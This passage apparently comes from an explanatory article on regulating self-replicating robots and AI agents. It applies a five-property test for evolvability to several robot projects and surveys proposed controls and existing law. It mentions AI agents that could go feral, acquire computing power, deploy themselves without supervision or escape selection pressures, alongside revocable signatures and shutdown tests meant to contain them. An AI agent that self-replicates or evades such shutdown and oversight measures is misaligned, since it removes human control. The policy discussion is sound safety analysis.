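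Complete control is hard to achieve for software, because anyone with a computer can copy it. It is more realistic for robots as long as they need a clinic and processors to reproduce. Exact replicators may not need such strict control, since selection can favor escape only if there are heritable variants. Very few variants arise when one copy in a million is altered, but a population designed to mutate produces new ones in every generation.

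Boudry supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. In his earlier essay, he wrote that people must actively prevent the conditions that would let such agents go feral. The two sides therefore agree on a minimum rule, but somebody still has to decide which systems it covers.

Rana and Singh offer a test for that. They would ask whether a system has five properties that together make evolution possible. They wrote with AI agents in mind, but the test also separates the robot projects quite well:

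| Property | ARE's planned robot population | Ellery's planned lunar machine | The Cornell stack of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | Partly, since people supply the organs | Yes | Yes, from finished cubes |
| Passes on stored information | Yes | Yes | No, people load the program |
| Produces variation | Yes, by design | Only through copying errors | No |
| Undergoes selection | Yes, through tests | Not by design | No |
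| Can act on its surroundings | In a laboratory | On the open lunar surface | On one table |

By this test, the Cornell stack needs no special rules, even though it made headlines for reproducing itself. Ellery's machine would operate outdoors, and a single copying error could give it all five properties.

Rana and Singh would require family records for every variant and fixed conditions for release. Under their rules, an AI agent could not acquire computing power or deploy itself without supervision, each variant would carry a signature that its makers could revoke, and developers would have to pass shutdown tests they had specified in advance. A birth clinic could adopt much of this by building only signed genotypes and refusing any parts orders placed by the robots themselves.

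Existing law covers self-reproducing robots only indirectly. Rana and Singh examine current AI frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk guidelines of the US standards institute NIST. They conclude that these frameworks deal with matters such as intended use, capability, oversight and cybersecurity, but do not by themselves identify when a system becomes an evolving population. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation mentions "self-evolving behaviour", but uses the term to mean machine learning. European law requires permission to release a genetically modified organism, but it defines an organism as a biological entity, so the requirement would not cover a robot.

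General safety rules would still apply to a self-reproducing robot, and its maker could be liable for damage. But product certification commonly approves one design and then checks that later units match it. Robots that copy themselves exactly could fit that system. In an evolving population every robot is a new design, so the authorities would have to approve each one or the process that produces them.

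The Foresight Guidelines, completed around 2000, are the closest thing to a specific standard. They state that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and they discourage evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems. They are voluntary and concern microscopic machines. They are based partly on the rules that biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA. The nanotechnology company Zyvex, which employed both Freitas and Merkle, was the first to support them. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that provided for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards.

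Freitas and Merkle wanted to go beyond voluntary rules. They opposed Joy's call to give up whole fields of research, but argued that national and international law should prohibit any replicator that is not inherently safe. They considered a replicator inherently safe if it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. Ellery's lunar machine might meet that definition if its error correction worked as planned, but Eiben's robots would not, however well people guarded the clinic, because they are meant to evolve.
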